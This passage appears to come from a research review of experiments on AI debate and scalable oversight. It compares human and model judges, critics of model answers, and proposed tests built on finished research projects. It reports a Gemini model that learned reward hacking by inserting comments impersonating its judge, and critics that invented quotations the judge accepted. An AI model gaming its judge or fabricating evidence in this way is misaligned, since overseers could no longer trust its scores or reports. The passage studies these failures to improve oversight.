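In the largest recent experiment with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments instead of using hidden texts. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, which some people wrongly believe never existed. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the two statements in three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. The researchers collected 507 judgments under several sets of rules.

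| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People's accuracy improved after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after they heard from a single consultant. An earlier experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people with strong prior beliefs, and its human judges were 70.1% accurate.

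The results for AI judges are mixed. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma is too large for that. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they were not really judging as non-experts. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one during discussion. Panels of seven judges from different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

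Human judgment did improve, but judges were right only 58% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is not much better than chance. Of the answers given with at least 85% confidence, 75% were correct, but only 28% of all answers were that confident. In her comments on prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued that experiments should test whether judges reach the correct answer very reliably, not just whether they do significantly better than a baseline. Debate with short arguments and untrained judges has not yet met that standard. Longer debates and better-prepared judges might do much better, and she would like to see those tested.

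### Taking the checker away from the judge

Researchers can also start with a checkable problem and withhold the checker from the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, each with a stronger model's answer, but not the tests or the solution. A critic read the same answer and could agree or disagree with it. Nobody told either model which side to take, so the wrong answers were genuine mistakes.

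Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models, mostly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked less of the work themselves when they had a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an updated account that adds mathematics, concludes that a judge needs a certain level of ability to benefit from debate.

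Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics problems, rewarding it according to how often a weaker Gemini model accepted its solutions. The judge did not have the answer key. Without a critic, the model soon learned *reward hacking*, raising its score by exploiting the judge's errors. By 60% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge in almost every solution, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

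The researchers then trained the model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% in a model trained on the real answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because an overseer without an answer key would have seen only the reward, with or without the critic, and would not have known when to stop training.

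Without a word limit, the critics won almost every debate because the judge favored long criticisms, so the researchers imposed one. With a weaker judge, the critics also learned to invent quotations, which the judge often accepted.

Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks without clear answers, because judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is only plausible. Someone judging a research plan cannot check it by redoing a calculation, as a mathematics judge can always try to do.

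### Research that finished after the training data ended

Sandwiching depends on experts who already know the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose finished research projects as another source of answers. They suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of such a project and comparing its next steps with those of human researchers. They also suggest having non-experts try to solve a problem from a finished project with the help of agents, to see which ways of reviewing the agents' work lead to the correct result.

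Suppose a laboratory spent a year testing whether a training method makes models more honest, and found in November that the method fails on larger models. An agent whose training data ends in June reads the laboratory's early notes and writes a memo predicting that the method will work. A reviewer who has not heard the result must decide whether to believe the memo. The reviewer can ask whether the tests measure honesty, whether the sample was large enough and whether anything else could explain the early success. A real overseer would ask the same questions, but here the experimenter already knows the result and can score the reviewer's verdict.

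The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues and by Epoch AI came close to this design, because they compared AI agents' work with human research that the models had not seen. But they tested how well agents do research. A test of oversight would score the people or models who judge that research, on both good and bad work.

Tests based on finished research have some of the same problems as tests based on forecasts of past events. The result may leak into the model's training data or reach the reviewer through a colleague. Knowing that one experiment failed doesn't show whether the one the agent recommended instead would have worked. The supply of usable projects is also limited, because the more recent training data of each new model already includes some of the results. Bowkis and colleagues note that using weaker models with earlier training data leaves more finished projects to choose from.

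The accepted result can also be wrong. In a test based on the physics of 1880, belief in the aether would have counted as correct. Experimenters can reduce this risk by choosing results that others have replicated, but then they leave out questions where the evidence is still weak.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau suggested a smaller test of research judgment. The judge has to decide whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. Since there may be other correct proofs, the judge can't settle the question by logic and has to consider which proof would be natural or clear. Scoring is easy because the answer is in the book, but the judge has to predict one author's choice.

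### How the four designs compare

| Test | Who knows the answer | What the judge can do | How closely the errors resemble real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 debate | Anyone who trusts the primality test, though nobody knows the factors | Follow both arguments and check single steps | It has a flaw that nobody can locate, but in an unusually simple argument |
| Square modulo N | The experimenter, with certainty | Guess or trust the adviser | Hardly at all |
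| Sandwiching | Experts, or an experimenter with an answer key | Weigh arguments and look for contradictions | Fairly closely, except for mistakes that experts share |
| Finished research | The experimenter, from later results | Question methods, data and conclusions | Most closely, but only on questions that research has settled |

The judge's task is least realistic in the designs with the most certain answers. The question about squares has a certain answer, which good judgment doesn't help anyone find. Assessing the finished research project does require the right kind of judgment, but the answer may need revising in ten years.

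It also matters where the errors come from. Carro and colleagues told one debater to defend a false statement. A model defending an assigned falsehood may argue differently from one that has made an honest mistake or one that is hiding something without being told to. Elasky and colleagues let the models make their own mistakes, and Kenton and colleagues observed deceptive habits that no one had asked for. But both studies used tasks with a definite right answer. Combining natural errors with questions of judgment would be more informative than an experiment with just one of the two, and finished research seems the best place to look for such questions.

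Another advantage of finished research over sandwiching is that later evidence can expose a mistake that all the experts made at the time. In sandwiching, the answer key comes from experts, so a judge who shares their mistake will be marked correct.

Tests with known answers can cover only judgments that later evidence has settled. Researchers can use finished projects to test judgments about whether a training method worked or a measurement was sound, but no finished project shows whether an AI system far more capable than people was safe to deploy.
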